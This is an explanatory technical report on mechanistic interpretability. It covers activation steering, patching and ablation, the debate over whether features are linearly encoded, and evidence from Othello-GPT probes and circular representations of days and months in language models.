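# What activation interventions can establish when model features may not be linearly encoded

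## Features, directions and the three kinds of intervention

In an activation intervention, a researcher runs a neural network on an input, changes some of the numbers it computes on the way to its output, and records how the output changes. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms trained networks carry out. If changing an internal quantity turns "king" into "queen" in the output, that quantity presumably has something to do with gender. What else the researcher can conclude depends on how the network stores gender. Most standard interventions rely on information lying along straight lines or flat planes, but some of the information in networks does not.

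### Activations, features and the tools for finding them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, often containing thousands of numbers. This vector is called the activation, or hidden state, and each number in it is the value of one neuron. One can picture an activation as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

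A feature is a property of the input, such as the language of a text or the day of the week it mentions, that the network may encode in its activations and use to compute its output. To encode a feature, the activations must vary with it regularly enough for someone to recover it from them. For the network to use the feature, its output must also depend on that variation.

A probe tests whether activations encode a feature. It is a small model, usually linear, that a researcher trains on labelled activations to predict the feature. A linear probe computes w·h + b, where h is the activation, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that a successful probe does not guarantee that the network uses the information.

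Sparse autoencoders are used to look for features without labelled data. An encoder turns the activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the entries, though in practice the reconstruction is never perfect. Researchers then inspect the inputs that make an entry large and name the entry after what those inputs have in common. The decoder can only add up fixed directions, one for each active entry, so the method assumes that features are encoded linearly.

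### Three interventions on one activation

Suppose a layer of a network has two neurons. On one input, called the base, the layer's activation is h = (3, 4). If the feature of interest has the direction v = (1, 0), its value on the base is v·h = 3. On another input, called the source, the activation is s = (5, 0).

| Intervention | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, with strength c = 2 | h + c·v | (5, 4) |
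| Patching the whole activation | s | (5, 0) |
| Patching the subspace along v | h + (v·s − v·h)·v | (5, 4) |
| Ablating the direction v | h − (v·h)·v | (0, 4) |

Steering and subspace patching agree here only because the 2 that steering adds equals the difference between 3 and 5. From a base of (4, 3), steering gives (6, 3) and patching gives (5, 3). Steering adds the same amount whatever the input, whereas patching sets the feature to a value the network produced on another input.

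A researcher can ablate an activation by setting all of it to zero, which gives (0, 0), or by setting only its component along v to zero. Mean ablation substitutes an average, so if the first coordinate averages 1 over a dataset, the result is (1, 4). Resample ablation substitutes the value from a randomly chosen input. In every case, the researcher takes some score of the output in the normal run and subtracts the same score in the run with the intervention. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) describe this difference as an indirect effect in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*.

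The three interventions test different things, and success with one does not imply success with another. Suppose a third neuron has the value 7 on every input. Patching it does nothing, since every source input supplies the same 7, but steering it up to 20 may change the output a great deal. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use this possibility to argue that steering can show how to control a network without showing how the network reasons. In their account, ablation can show that a network uses a concept, but not how it uses it.

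*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Denoising copies an activation from a run with the right answer into a run on a corrupted prompt, which tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the correct one, which tests whether the activation it replaces is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations.

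Patching and ablation can disagree even in a fully understood model. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) gives a construction in which patching any one of several components flips the decision, but ablating any one of them in the weights does not. A patch changes the output in proportion to the difference between the source and base values, while an ablation changes it in proportion to the base value alone. If each component contributes 0.5 to a decision margin of 1, ablating one leaves the decision unchanged, but patching in a large enough value of the opposite sign flips it.

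### A line, a flat subspace, or neither

The activations (3, 4), (4, 3) and (5, 0) are all at distance 5 from the origin, so they help distinguish three claims that people often confuse.

A feature may be one-dimensional. Then a single direction carries it, as v did above, and its value is a coordinate along that direction.

A feature may need several dimensions and still lie in a linear subspace. Suppose all activations lie on a circle, and the angle encodes the day of the week. No single direction gives the day, because the angle depends on both coordinates. The plane encodes only the day, so patching the entire plane changes the day without changing other features. Language models do represent days and months in circles.

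A feature may also be nonlinear. If the activations vary in length too, the angle can encode the day while the length encodes a word's position in the sentence. Replacing the plane, or any line inside it, then changes both features. Isolating the position requires the length √(h₁² + h₂²), which is not a linear function of h.

Some of the disagreement over linearity is about which of these claims is meant. A circular feature is a counterexample to the claim that every feature is a direction, but it is consistent with the claim that every feature has its own flat subspace. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, therefore count circular features as compatible with linearity.

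### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode features as directions in activation space. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak form, in which some or many of the features that networks use are directions, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority are. Smith considered the weak form well supported but the strong form speculative, because finding linear features, however many, doesn't show that the remaining ones are linear. In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title than "could be wrong". The post also raised the possibility that some knowledge is not explicitly represented anywhere in a network. For example, a chess program that prefers a move because of a deep tree search may have no internal variable that represents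 the reasons for that preference.

Read literally, the strong form would be refuted by a single clear counterexample. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, observe that the weak form is close to unfalsifiable, because it is compatible with any number of failures. They also found that many papers examine neither form and assume linearity to justify a probe, a sparse autoencoder or a steering vector. For interventions, that assumption matters more than whether the strong form is true. A steering experiment requires the feature being steered to be linear in the model and layer used, and the weak form doesn't imply that any particular feature is linear.

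Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, divided the hypothesis along another line, by what "linear" means. They considered binary concepts such as male/female, and distinguished three claims:

- **Subspace:** the differences between paired words (woman minus man, queen minus king) all lie along one direction.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read off the probability of the concept.
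- **Intervention:** adding a suitable vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

None of these obviously implies the others. To connect them, Park and colleagues started from the last step of a language model, which gives each word in the vocabulary a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ), where λ is the final activation and γ is a fixed vector for that word. If the differences between the word vectors of all male/female pairs point along one direction, γ̄, then the log-odds between "king" and "queen" are a positive multiple of λ·γ̄, so γ̄ serves as a probe. If the differences between the activations for pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", point along one direction, λ̄, then adding cλ̄ to λ makes the target concept more probable as c grows, without affecting any concept that can vary independently of gender.

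So measuring a concept takes one vector and changing it takes another. The two coincide only under a particular inner product (a rule for measuring lengths and angles), which Park and colleagues constructed so that independent concepts are at right angles. Training does not determine this inner product, because one can transform the activations and the word vectors in compensating ways without changing any output. The theorems are also limited to binary concepts and, as Lee and colleagues stress, to the last layer, where the formula with exp(λ·γ) applies. Researchers do much of their steering and patching in the middle layers, which the theorems do not cover.

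The two-neuron example shows the difference between reading and writing. Suppose every activation is put in new coordinates by adding the second number to the first, so that (3, 4) becomes (7, 4), and the next layer undoes the change. The network computes what it did before. The steering vector is still (1, 0), but the probe has to become (1, −1) to return the value 3. If (1, 0) is used as both probe and steering vector, projecting it out gives (0, 4) in the new coordinates. That is (−4, 4) in the old coordinates, where the original ablation gave (0, 4). Yao and colleagues conclude that probes and steering vectors are different mathematical objects, even where a program stores them as the same list of numbers. An ablation "along a direction" therefore depends on a choice of inner product, which papers seldom mention.

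Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, draw a related distinction between linear representation, where the network writes features into the activation linearly, and linear accessibility, where a linear decoder can recover them. Linear representation does not guarantee linear accessibility. Classical results on sparse signals imply that, if the decoder may be nonlinear, on the order of k·log(m/k) neurons can store m features, of which at most k are active at once.

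### Where each intervention relies on linearity

In the earlier example, the day of the week is the angle on a circle of radius 5, but suppose we treat it as if it were a direction.

Steering adds the same vector to the activation for every input, but rotating points around a circle requires a different vector for each point. For example, a quarter turn moves (3, 4) to (−4, 3), a step of (−7, −1), and moves (5, 0) to (0, 5), a step of (−5, 5). If a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, a vector that moves one day to the correct point will move another off the circle.

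Subspace patching assumes that the coordinates it leaves unchanged hold nothing relevant to the feature. Patching the first coordinate of (3, 4) from the source (5, 0) gave (5, 4), which has one coordinate from each of two days. Its length is about 6.4, but this network only produces activations of length 5 on ordinary inputs. The patched activation is therefore off-distribution, and training doesn't constrain what the later layers do with it.

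Researchers who ablate a feature by projection assume that the projection removes it. Projecting out the first coordinate of (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Only two points on the circle, (3, 4) and (−3, 4), have a second coordinate of 4, so the ablated activation still narrows the day down to two candidates.

These errors may not appear in the output. If the later layers depend only on whether the first coordinate exceeds 4, the impossible activation (5, 4) produces the same output as the genuine (5, 0), and the experiment appears to succeed.

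### Causal abstraction and distributed alignment search

So far the direction v was given. In a real network, researchers have to find it, and they need a criterion for whether they have. Under causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network that computes the logical AND of two inputs p and q, each 0 or 1. The first neuron computes 0.94p − 0.34q, the second computes 0.34p + 0.94q, and the output is "true" when their sum exceeds 1.8. The candidate algorithm copies p into a variable V₁ and q into a variable V₂, then takes their AND. The first neuron depends mostly on p, so one might match it to V₁.

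We can test the guess by patching V₁ from the source input (1, 1) into the base input (0, 1), in both the algorithm and the network. In the algorithm, V₁ becomes 1 and V₂ is already 1, so the output turns true. In the network, the first neuron goes from −0.34 to 0.60 while the second stays at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54 and the output remains false, so the guess is wrong.

The algorithm is still present, but in different coordinates. Rotating the activation by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates that equal p and q exactly. Patching the first from the source and rotating back gives neuron values of 0.60 and 1.28. These sum to 1.88, and the output is true, which matches the algorithm's output.

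Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of patches after which the network gives the predicted output. The rotated coordinate passes on all sixteen pairs of base and source. The single neuron fails only on the pair just described, so a wrong alignment scores 94%. A high accuracy means little without a baseline, such as the 75% that always answering "false" would score here.

The rotation is an example of an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses activations so that chosen coordinates stand for the variables of an algorithm. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds such a map by training:

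1. The researcher picks a layer and decides how many coordinates each variable gets.
2. For many pairs of base and source inputs, the algorithm supplies the output that should follow a patch.
3. The program rotates both activations, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's, while the network's own weights stay frozen.

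Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are both matching or both mismatched, that is, whether (w = x) = (y = z). Accuracy in the first layer reached 100% with eight coordinates for each of the two equalities, compared with 60% for the best assignment of whole neurons found by brute-force search. They then searched for the identity of w inside the "w = x" subspace and got 51%, about chance, so the network seems to hold the relation itself there.

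In their other experiment, they tuned BERT, a language model, to predict whether one sentence entails another. DAS found a subspace that matched the variable "this word entails that word", again with 100% accuracy. Here, though, a second search inside the subspace recovered the identities of the individual words with 97% to 98% accuracy. The subspace encoded the two words, and later layers could compute the entailment relation from them, so the 100% accuracy did not show that the subspace encoded the relation itself.

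DAS limits itself to rotations, and so to flat subspaces, largely for convenience. Geiger and colleagues note that any invertible, differentiable function would work in principle. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) compare three families of alignment map: the identity (which takes neurons as they are), linear maps, and nonlinear maps built from invertible neural networks. They also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map is unrestricted. A good DAS score is therefore informative partly because DAS allows only rotations, and that restriction is justified only if the feature is linear.

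## Othello board states and the evidence for linear features

The best-known dispute over whether a network encodes something linearly concerns a small model of the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of the moves does not directly show which player holds each square.

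### A board that linear probes could not read

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models), on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model has eight layers and activations of 512 numbers. Its input is a list of squares such as "D3, E3", with one token per move, and nothing in its training describes the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When they chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation.

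Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got 20% to 23% of squares wrong, depending on the layer, which was not much better than the 27% to 29% they got wrong on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the seventh layer. They concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

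A flexible probe can be accurate because it computes the board itself instead of reading it from the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this worry about the experiment. As a control, the same nonlinear probes were tested on the random network, where they still made over 25% errors, which counts against the simplest version of the worry. An intervention gave stronger evidence.

To change a square from white to black, Li and colleagues froze the probe and adjusted the activation x by gradient descent:

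x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

Here L measures the mismatch between the probe's reading and the desired board, and α is the step size. They edited the activation of the latest move at the fourth layer and again at each later layer, because otherwise the later layers bring back information from before the edit. If the desired board had N legal moves, they took the model's top N predictions and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves missing from them. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach.

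### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained model but relabeled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A black disc is therefore "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's.

| Probe | Lowest accuracy at any layer | Highest accuracy at any layer |
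|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

With the new labels, the linear probe reached 99% accuracy at layer 4 and peaked at layer 6, with layers numbered from 0 to 7. The black/white figures come from Nanda and colleagues' own comparison. Li and colleagues' linear probes had done slightly better, at 77% to 80%, but were still far less accurate than the nonlinear ones.

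The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe works. Suppose one coordinate of the activation, s, is +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and another, t, is +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black when s and t have the same sign, so black discs lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the black points from the white ones, so no linear probe can read the colour, even though one can read ownership directly from s. A probe with one hidden layer can compute |s + t|, which is 2 for black discs and 0 for white ones.

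The 75% ceiling fits this explanation. Averaged over a whole game, about half the squares are empty, and whether a square is empty doesn't depend on whose turn it is. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 75%.

Nanda and colleagues also edited the board by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" vector to the activation at each layer. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 with no intervention and 0.12 with the gradient method. Erasing a disc left 0.02. In this model, the same vector could therefore be used both to read the board state and to change it, which is not guaranteed (see the previous section).

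The two kinds of edit worked about equally well, although they used different descriptions of the feature. At any single move, turning a black disc white and turning one of my discs into yours are the same change to the board, so both descriptions predict the same new legal moves. The success of the gradient edits therefore showed that the model used information about the board, but not that black and white were the right variables. One fixed vector works on both players' turns, which supports "mine" and "yours", because a "black" vector would have to reverse its sign after every move. Some of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, also provide evidence that doesn't depend on the probes, since they attend only to every second move, and so only to one player's moves.

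Nanda and colleagues found that editing too few layers did not change the predictions, perhaps because later layers still use earlier information or undo the edit. They also found that from about the middle of the game, the model often computed the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the full board. It may have a shortcut for late positions, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. Board edits still worked in these positions, leaving 0.11 errors compared with 1.99. So editing the board representation can control the output even where the unedited model may partly bypass that representation.

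Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how much of the probes' accuracy could be matched without using the model. Garg trained classifiers on summaries of the move list that recorded who had placed each disc and when, but ignored flips. These classifiers predicted black, white or empty with 80% accuracy, compared with 74% for a linear probe on the model's activations. For mine, yours or empty, the classifiers reached 81% and the linear probe 99%. The linear mine/yours probe is therefore strong evidence that the model tracks flips, but the linear black/white probe is no evidence of this.

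Later work extends the result to other models. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), linear board representations appear even in transformers with one layer and one attention head, and become stronger with depth. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) stresses that squares and colours are distinct concepts, a structure that a collection of independent linear probes ignores.

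### Can relabelling rescue every counterexample?

Othello-GPT seemed to be a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis until researchers found that linear probes could recover the board state if discs were labeled as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of black or white. A defender of the hypothesis might hope that a linear encoding will also be found for every other apparent counterexample.

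Nanda and colleagues give an example where the choice of variable seems arbitrary. Suppose a network that computes gravity has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. We can call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity that appears in Newton's law. Any feature that a network has merely rescaled can be made linear by redefining the variable.

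Other features can't be. In the previous section's example, the angle θ of a two-neuron activation encoded the day of the week and its length r encoded a word's position. Every linear readout of that activation has the form

w·h = |w| · r · cos(θ − φ)

where φ is the angle of w. For a given position, this value changes with the day. No linear readout can therefore equal the position, its square, or any other function of position alone, except a constant. The recurrent network discussed later in this report poses a similar problem.

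One could still define new variables that mix day and position, such as r·cos θ and r·sin θ. These are linear by construction because they are the values of the two neurons. "Mine" also mixes two variables, colour and turn, but later layers can use it directly. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player moving, not on their colour. A layer that needs a word's position can't get it from r·cos θ alone.

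Without some such restriction, the hypothesis is empty because, as Lee and colleagues object, its defenders can always redefine the features after a failure. Sutter and colleagues prove an extreme case, in which an unrestricted alignment map can match a network to any algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that result as a consequence of a minimal definition of "implementing" an algorithm. They argue that a good explanation must do more, and in particular must help predict what the system will do on inputs nobody has examined.

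The Othello relabelling meets this standard well. Anyone can compute the new labels from the move list without looking at the activations, the same rule applies to every square and both players, and the resulting vectors correctly change the model's predictions on new games. A relabelling chosen only because it makes one probe linear would have none of these advantages.

### Evidence from language models

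Researchers found evidence of linear structure in language models before Othello-GPT, but its strength depended on what they measured. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, scored 75% on analogies of the form "man is to woman as king is to what?", which researchers solved by adding and subtracting the vectors. Lee and colleagues recount that its accuracy fell below 30% on a larger and more varied test.

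More recent studies probe whole models. Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama-2 to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of people, works and news headlines. Marks and Tegmark found directions that separate true statements from false ones. Garg compared the published scores with those of a classifier trained only on the spelling or wording of the input. In the table, scores for places and dates are R², the share of the variation that the probe explains, and the last row gives accuracy. Ranges cover a smaller and a larger model.

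| Target | From the text alone | Linear probe on activations |
|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88–0.91 |
| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80–0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22–0.36 |
| Dates of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79–0.83 |
| Release dates of entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79–0.89 |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.56–0.75 |
| Truth, trained on number comparisons and tested on translations | 0.49 | 0.97 |

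The worldwide map and the truth direction are well supported. The truth result is persuasive because the probe was trained on statements about which number is larger and then worked on Spanish–English translations, where the wording from its training data was no help. On the number comparisons, wording alone gives 97% to 99%, so a high probe score there would be weak evidence. The New York scores are no better than those from borough names and numbers in the text.

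These results are about reading features from a model's activations. For sentiment, there is evidence from both reading and intervention. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which linear probes detect whether a text is positive or negative and added vectors shift the model's output. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, though they noted that some linear features need several dimensions. Most of the searches they list looked only for linear representations, so the failure to find nonlinear ones is weaker evidence against them than it sounds.

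Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked when linear structure appears. They studied factual relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city, and tested whether a single linear map could stand in for the model's computation:

o ≈ W·s + b

Here s is the activation for the subject (say, "Miles Davis") at a middle layer, and o is the final activation from which the model predicts the object ("trumpet"). They estimated W and b for each relation by averaging the model's local slopes over eight examples. This linearity concerns the step from one activation to another, which is different from a feature having a direction. Their main test was an intervention in which they used the map to edit the subject's activation so that the model would name another object, such as "guitar", and recorded how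 often this worked.

The success rate correlated strongly (r = 0.82) with how often a relation's subjects and objects appeared together in the training data. It passed 90% once they had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for the language model OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. These thresholds held both early and late in training.

Rare relations usually had low accuracy as well as poor linear maps, but there were exceptions. OLMo-7B named the constellation of a star correctly 84% of the time, while edits through the linear map succeeded only 44% of the time. These stars and constellations had appeared together about 21 times on average. The model evidently recalls them in a way that one linear map does not capture. The mechanism is unknown, but it may be a nonlinear code or many separately stored facts. Merullo and colleagues also leave open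 whether linear representations of common relations are more prevalent or just easier to find with current methods. The frequency result is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that frequency causes linearity.

### Why the theorems stop at the last layer

The softmax, the word-probability formula from the previous section, gives a mathematical reason to expect linear features at the end of a language model. Under this formula, the log-odds between two words a and b are λ·(γₐ − γ_b), where γₐ and γ_b are the words' vectors. This expression is linear in the final activation, λ.

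Suppose that changing "he" to "she" in one sentence moves the final activation by Δ, and that the same change in another sentence moves it by Δ′. Suppose too that the change shifts the log-odds of every pair of words by the same amount in both sentences. Then for every pair of words:

(Δ − Δ′) · (γₐ − γ_b) = 0

If the differences between word vectors span the whole space, the only solution is Δ = Δ′, so gender corresponds to the same step in both sentences. Ordinary text will not satisfy the condition exactly, but Merullo and colleagues cite a proof by Jiang and colleagues that gradient descent tends towards linear representations even when a matching condition of this kind fails.

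The argument doesn't carry over to earlier layers. If h is an activation in the middle of the network, then λ = F(h), where F is the nonlinear function computed by the remaining layers. The outputs constrain differences in F(h), not differences in h. For example, suppose h is a single number and F(h) = h³. Moving λ from 0 to 1 requires a step of 1 in h, while moving it from 7 to 8 requires a step of only about 0.09. The same change in the output can therefore correspond to quite different changes in h.

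Lee and colleagues found that studies tend to report the clearest linear features and the most effective steering in the middle layers. One broad study of features such as truthfulness and refusal got its best results at layer 15 of 28. Reports of nonlinear representations came most often from the last layer, where the theorems apply. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem. Nanda and colleagues suggest an informal reason for linear features that would apply at any depth. Each neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a linear feature in one step. That makes linear features convenient, but it doesn't prove that training produces them.

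### How networks learn linear codes, and how much they can hold

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked out how linear features develop during training in a simplified network. Their inputs have two binary properties, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). They take the vector from the average red circle to the average red square, and the corresponding vector for the blue shapes. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors, α, is 1 when they are parallel, as linearity requires, and 0 when they are at right angles.

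Othello-GPT is an extreme case. If s has a direction of its own, the vector from a white disc to a black one reverses between black's turn and white's, so colour scores −1 and "mine" scores +1.

In Yang and colleagues' model, one part of the activation depends on shape alone and another on the combination of shape and colour. The combined part has one sign for red squares and blue circles and the other for blue squares and red circles, the same pattern of opposite corners that defeated the black/white probe. If ν is the squared size of the combined part divided by that of the shape part, then

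α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

They solved the training equations exactly for a network with two linear layers. At the end of training, ν equals √(ν_x·ν_y), where ν_x and ν_y are the same ratio for the raw inputs and for the target outputs. If the raw inputs encode shape and the combination equally strongly (ν_x = 1) and the targets contain a slight trace of the combination (ν_y = 0.04), α ends at about 0.67. If the targets contain no trace of it, α reaches 1 whatever the value of ν_x. The form of the task can therefore produce a linear feature even when the data have no linear structure.

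In this theory, greater depth brings α closer to 1, while nonlinearities such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, lower it. Yang and colleagues found evidence in Gemma 4, a language model, and DINOv3, a vision model, that nonlinearities have this effect. Removing nonlinearities in these models also made linear probes generalise better. The exact solution assumes linear layers, two balanced properties and a final layer that is always optimal for the current activations, so its numbers don't transfer directly to language models. In one of their experiments, α levelled off well below 1 in a deep image network. When α is below 1, no single steering vector can have exactly the right direction for both red and blue shapes.

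If a language model encodes its features linearly, it also needs enough neurons to hold them all. Garg and colleagues proved that about k²·log m neurons are enough to store m features that linear probes can read, if at most k of them are active at once. The features are assigned directions that are nearly at right angles. If any two directions overlap by less than ε/k, then k active features can disturb the reading of any one feature by at most ε in total. High-dimensional spaces have room for so many of these directions that, for a given k, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

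They also proved a nearly matching lower bound. Doubling the number of active features requires roughly four times as many neurons with a linear readout and roughly twice as many with a nonlinear one. A limited number of neurons is therefore no argument against linear features, although a network that must keep many features active at once would need fewer neurons with a nonlinear readout.

The proof also implies that the directions that store different features need not be nearly perpendicular to each other, and neither do the probes that read them. Each probe only has to be nearly perpendicular to the storage directions of the other features. Two accurate probes can therefore point in almost the same direction, in which case steering along one also changes the other's output.

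## Days, months and numbers on circles and helices

Language models arrange days and months in circles, and they place numbers and line lengths on more complicated curves. A straight line suits some features badly. A line running from Monday to Sunday, for example, would put two neighbouring days as far apart as possible. Researchers have tested all of these circles and curves by intervening on them.

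### Defining a multidimensional feature

Any two directions span a plane, so a plane may simply hold two separate features. To exclude such cases, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two parts, a and b, that meet one of two conditions:

- **Separable:** a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b). The latitude and longitude of place names might be an example.
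- **Mixture:** the inputs fall into two groups that never overlap, and one group needs fewer dimensions because b is constant there. An example is a dog's breed, if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into independent parts a and b or shows that it is a mixture. Real activations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b at any rotation, or how many bits one part reveals about the other. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

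Suppose four equally common seasons lie at the corners of a square. With axes parallel to the sides, the two coordinates are independent, so their mutual information is zero and the feature reduces to two binary features. Seven equally common days, evenly spaced on a circle, can't be split this way. Even at the rotation that minimizes it, the mutual information between the coordinates is about 1.95 bits, and no narrow band contains more than two of the seven points.

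These definitions are purely statistical, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge. An irreducible feature may still have no effect on the output.

### Finding circles with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can help find circles, even though it rebuilds activations by adding up fixed directions. Two directions are enough to span a circle's plane, but nearly every point on the circle would then need both, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Training therefore tends to spread many directions around the circle, with only a few active for any one point. Neighbouring directions are similar, so clustering can find them.

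Engels and colleagues clustered an autoencoder's directions by similarity, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and plotted the results along their principal components, the directions in which the points vary most. In GPT-2, a small, early language model, they divided about 25,000 directions into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly half of the clusters by eye. Three clusters each formed a circle, one with the days of the week in order, one with the months and one with the years of the twentieth century. When they ranked all 1,000 clusters by a combination of the two indices, the days came 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. Combining the indices differently moved the months down to 105th, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

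They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger model. On these circles, "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. They inspected about 2,000 clusters in this model and found no other clear case. They don't know whether such features are rare, usually have more than two dimensions, or are missed by their method.

### Writing another day into the circle

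To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Seven days combined with seven durations give 49 prompts, and twelve months with twelve durations give 144.

| Model | Correct on weekdays (of 49) | Correct on months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

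Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task. Mistral got all seven "seven days from" prompts wrong, although moving seven days around a circle of weekdays leads back to the starting day. Of its 18 wrong answers on weekdays, 13 were exactly one day early. Even if Mistral stores the starting day on a circle, it evidently does not add durations by rotating accurately around it.

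The intervention changes the starting day at one layer, at the token that names it:

1. Collect the activations x at that token for all the prompts, and reduce them to their top five principal components with a matrix W.
2. Fit a linear map P from the five components to a plane, so that day number α lands as close as possible to (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)). Monday is day 0 and belongs at (1, 0), while Wednesday belongs at about (−0.22, 0.97).
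3. To turn Monday into Wednesday, put Wednesday's ideal point, c′, in the plane and replace everything outside the plane with its average over the prompts.
4. Run the remaining layers and subtract the score (logit) of the new correct answer from that of the original one. A negative difference means that the new answer is ahead.

In symbols, the edited activation is

x* = x̄ + Wᵀ·P⁺·(c′ − P·W·x̄)

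where x̄ is the average activation and P⁺ maps a point in the plane back to the five components. The edit uses only the label of the new day and copies nothing from a run on another prompt.

Engels and colleagues ran 294 such edits for weekdays and 1,584 for months in each of the two larger models. In the early layers, the edits worked almost as well as patching the whole activation from a prompt with the new day. They usually worked better than patching only the top five principal components. The edits became less effective from about layer 15, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt.

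The comparison somewhat favors the circle edit over patching the five components. Patching them leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, and the rest may still carry the original day, while the circle edit averages that information away. The experiment therefore shows that the plane is sufficient for the task when the rest of the activation holds no conflicting information about the day, but not that the unedited model relies on the plane alone.

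The fit in step 2 is also flexible. With five adjustable weights for each coordinate and only seven days to place, it could arrange the days roughly in a circle even if their order in the activations were arbitrary. A second experiment reduces this worry. Engels and colleagues fitted the circle inside a plane they had found without using the task prompts, by clustering autoencoder directions at layer 8 of Mistral. Edits at layer 8 gave an average score difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the original method. The autoencoder's plane also transferred better to other layers. When they used the two layer-8 fits at layer 6, the autoencoder version still gave −2.32, but the original version gave 0.03, so it no longer worked.

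### Seven regions or a continuous angle

The edits so far placed the activation at one of seven points. Engels and colleagues also moved it to other points in the plane, at 100 angles and at distances from the center of up to twice the circle's radius. Most of these activations are off-distribution. For each one, they recorded which day Mistral ranked highest, and concluded that the model reads the day from the angle.

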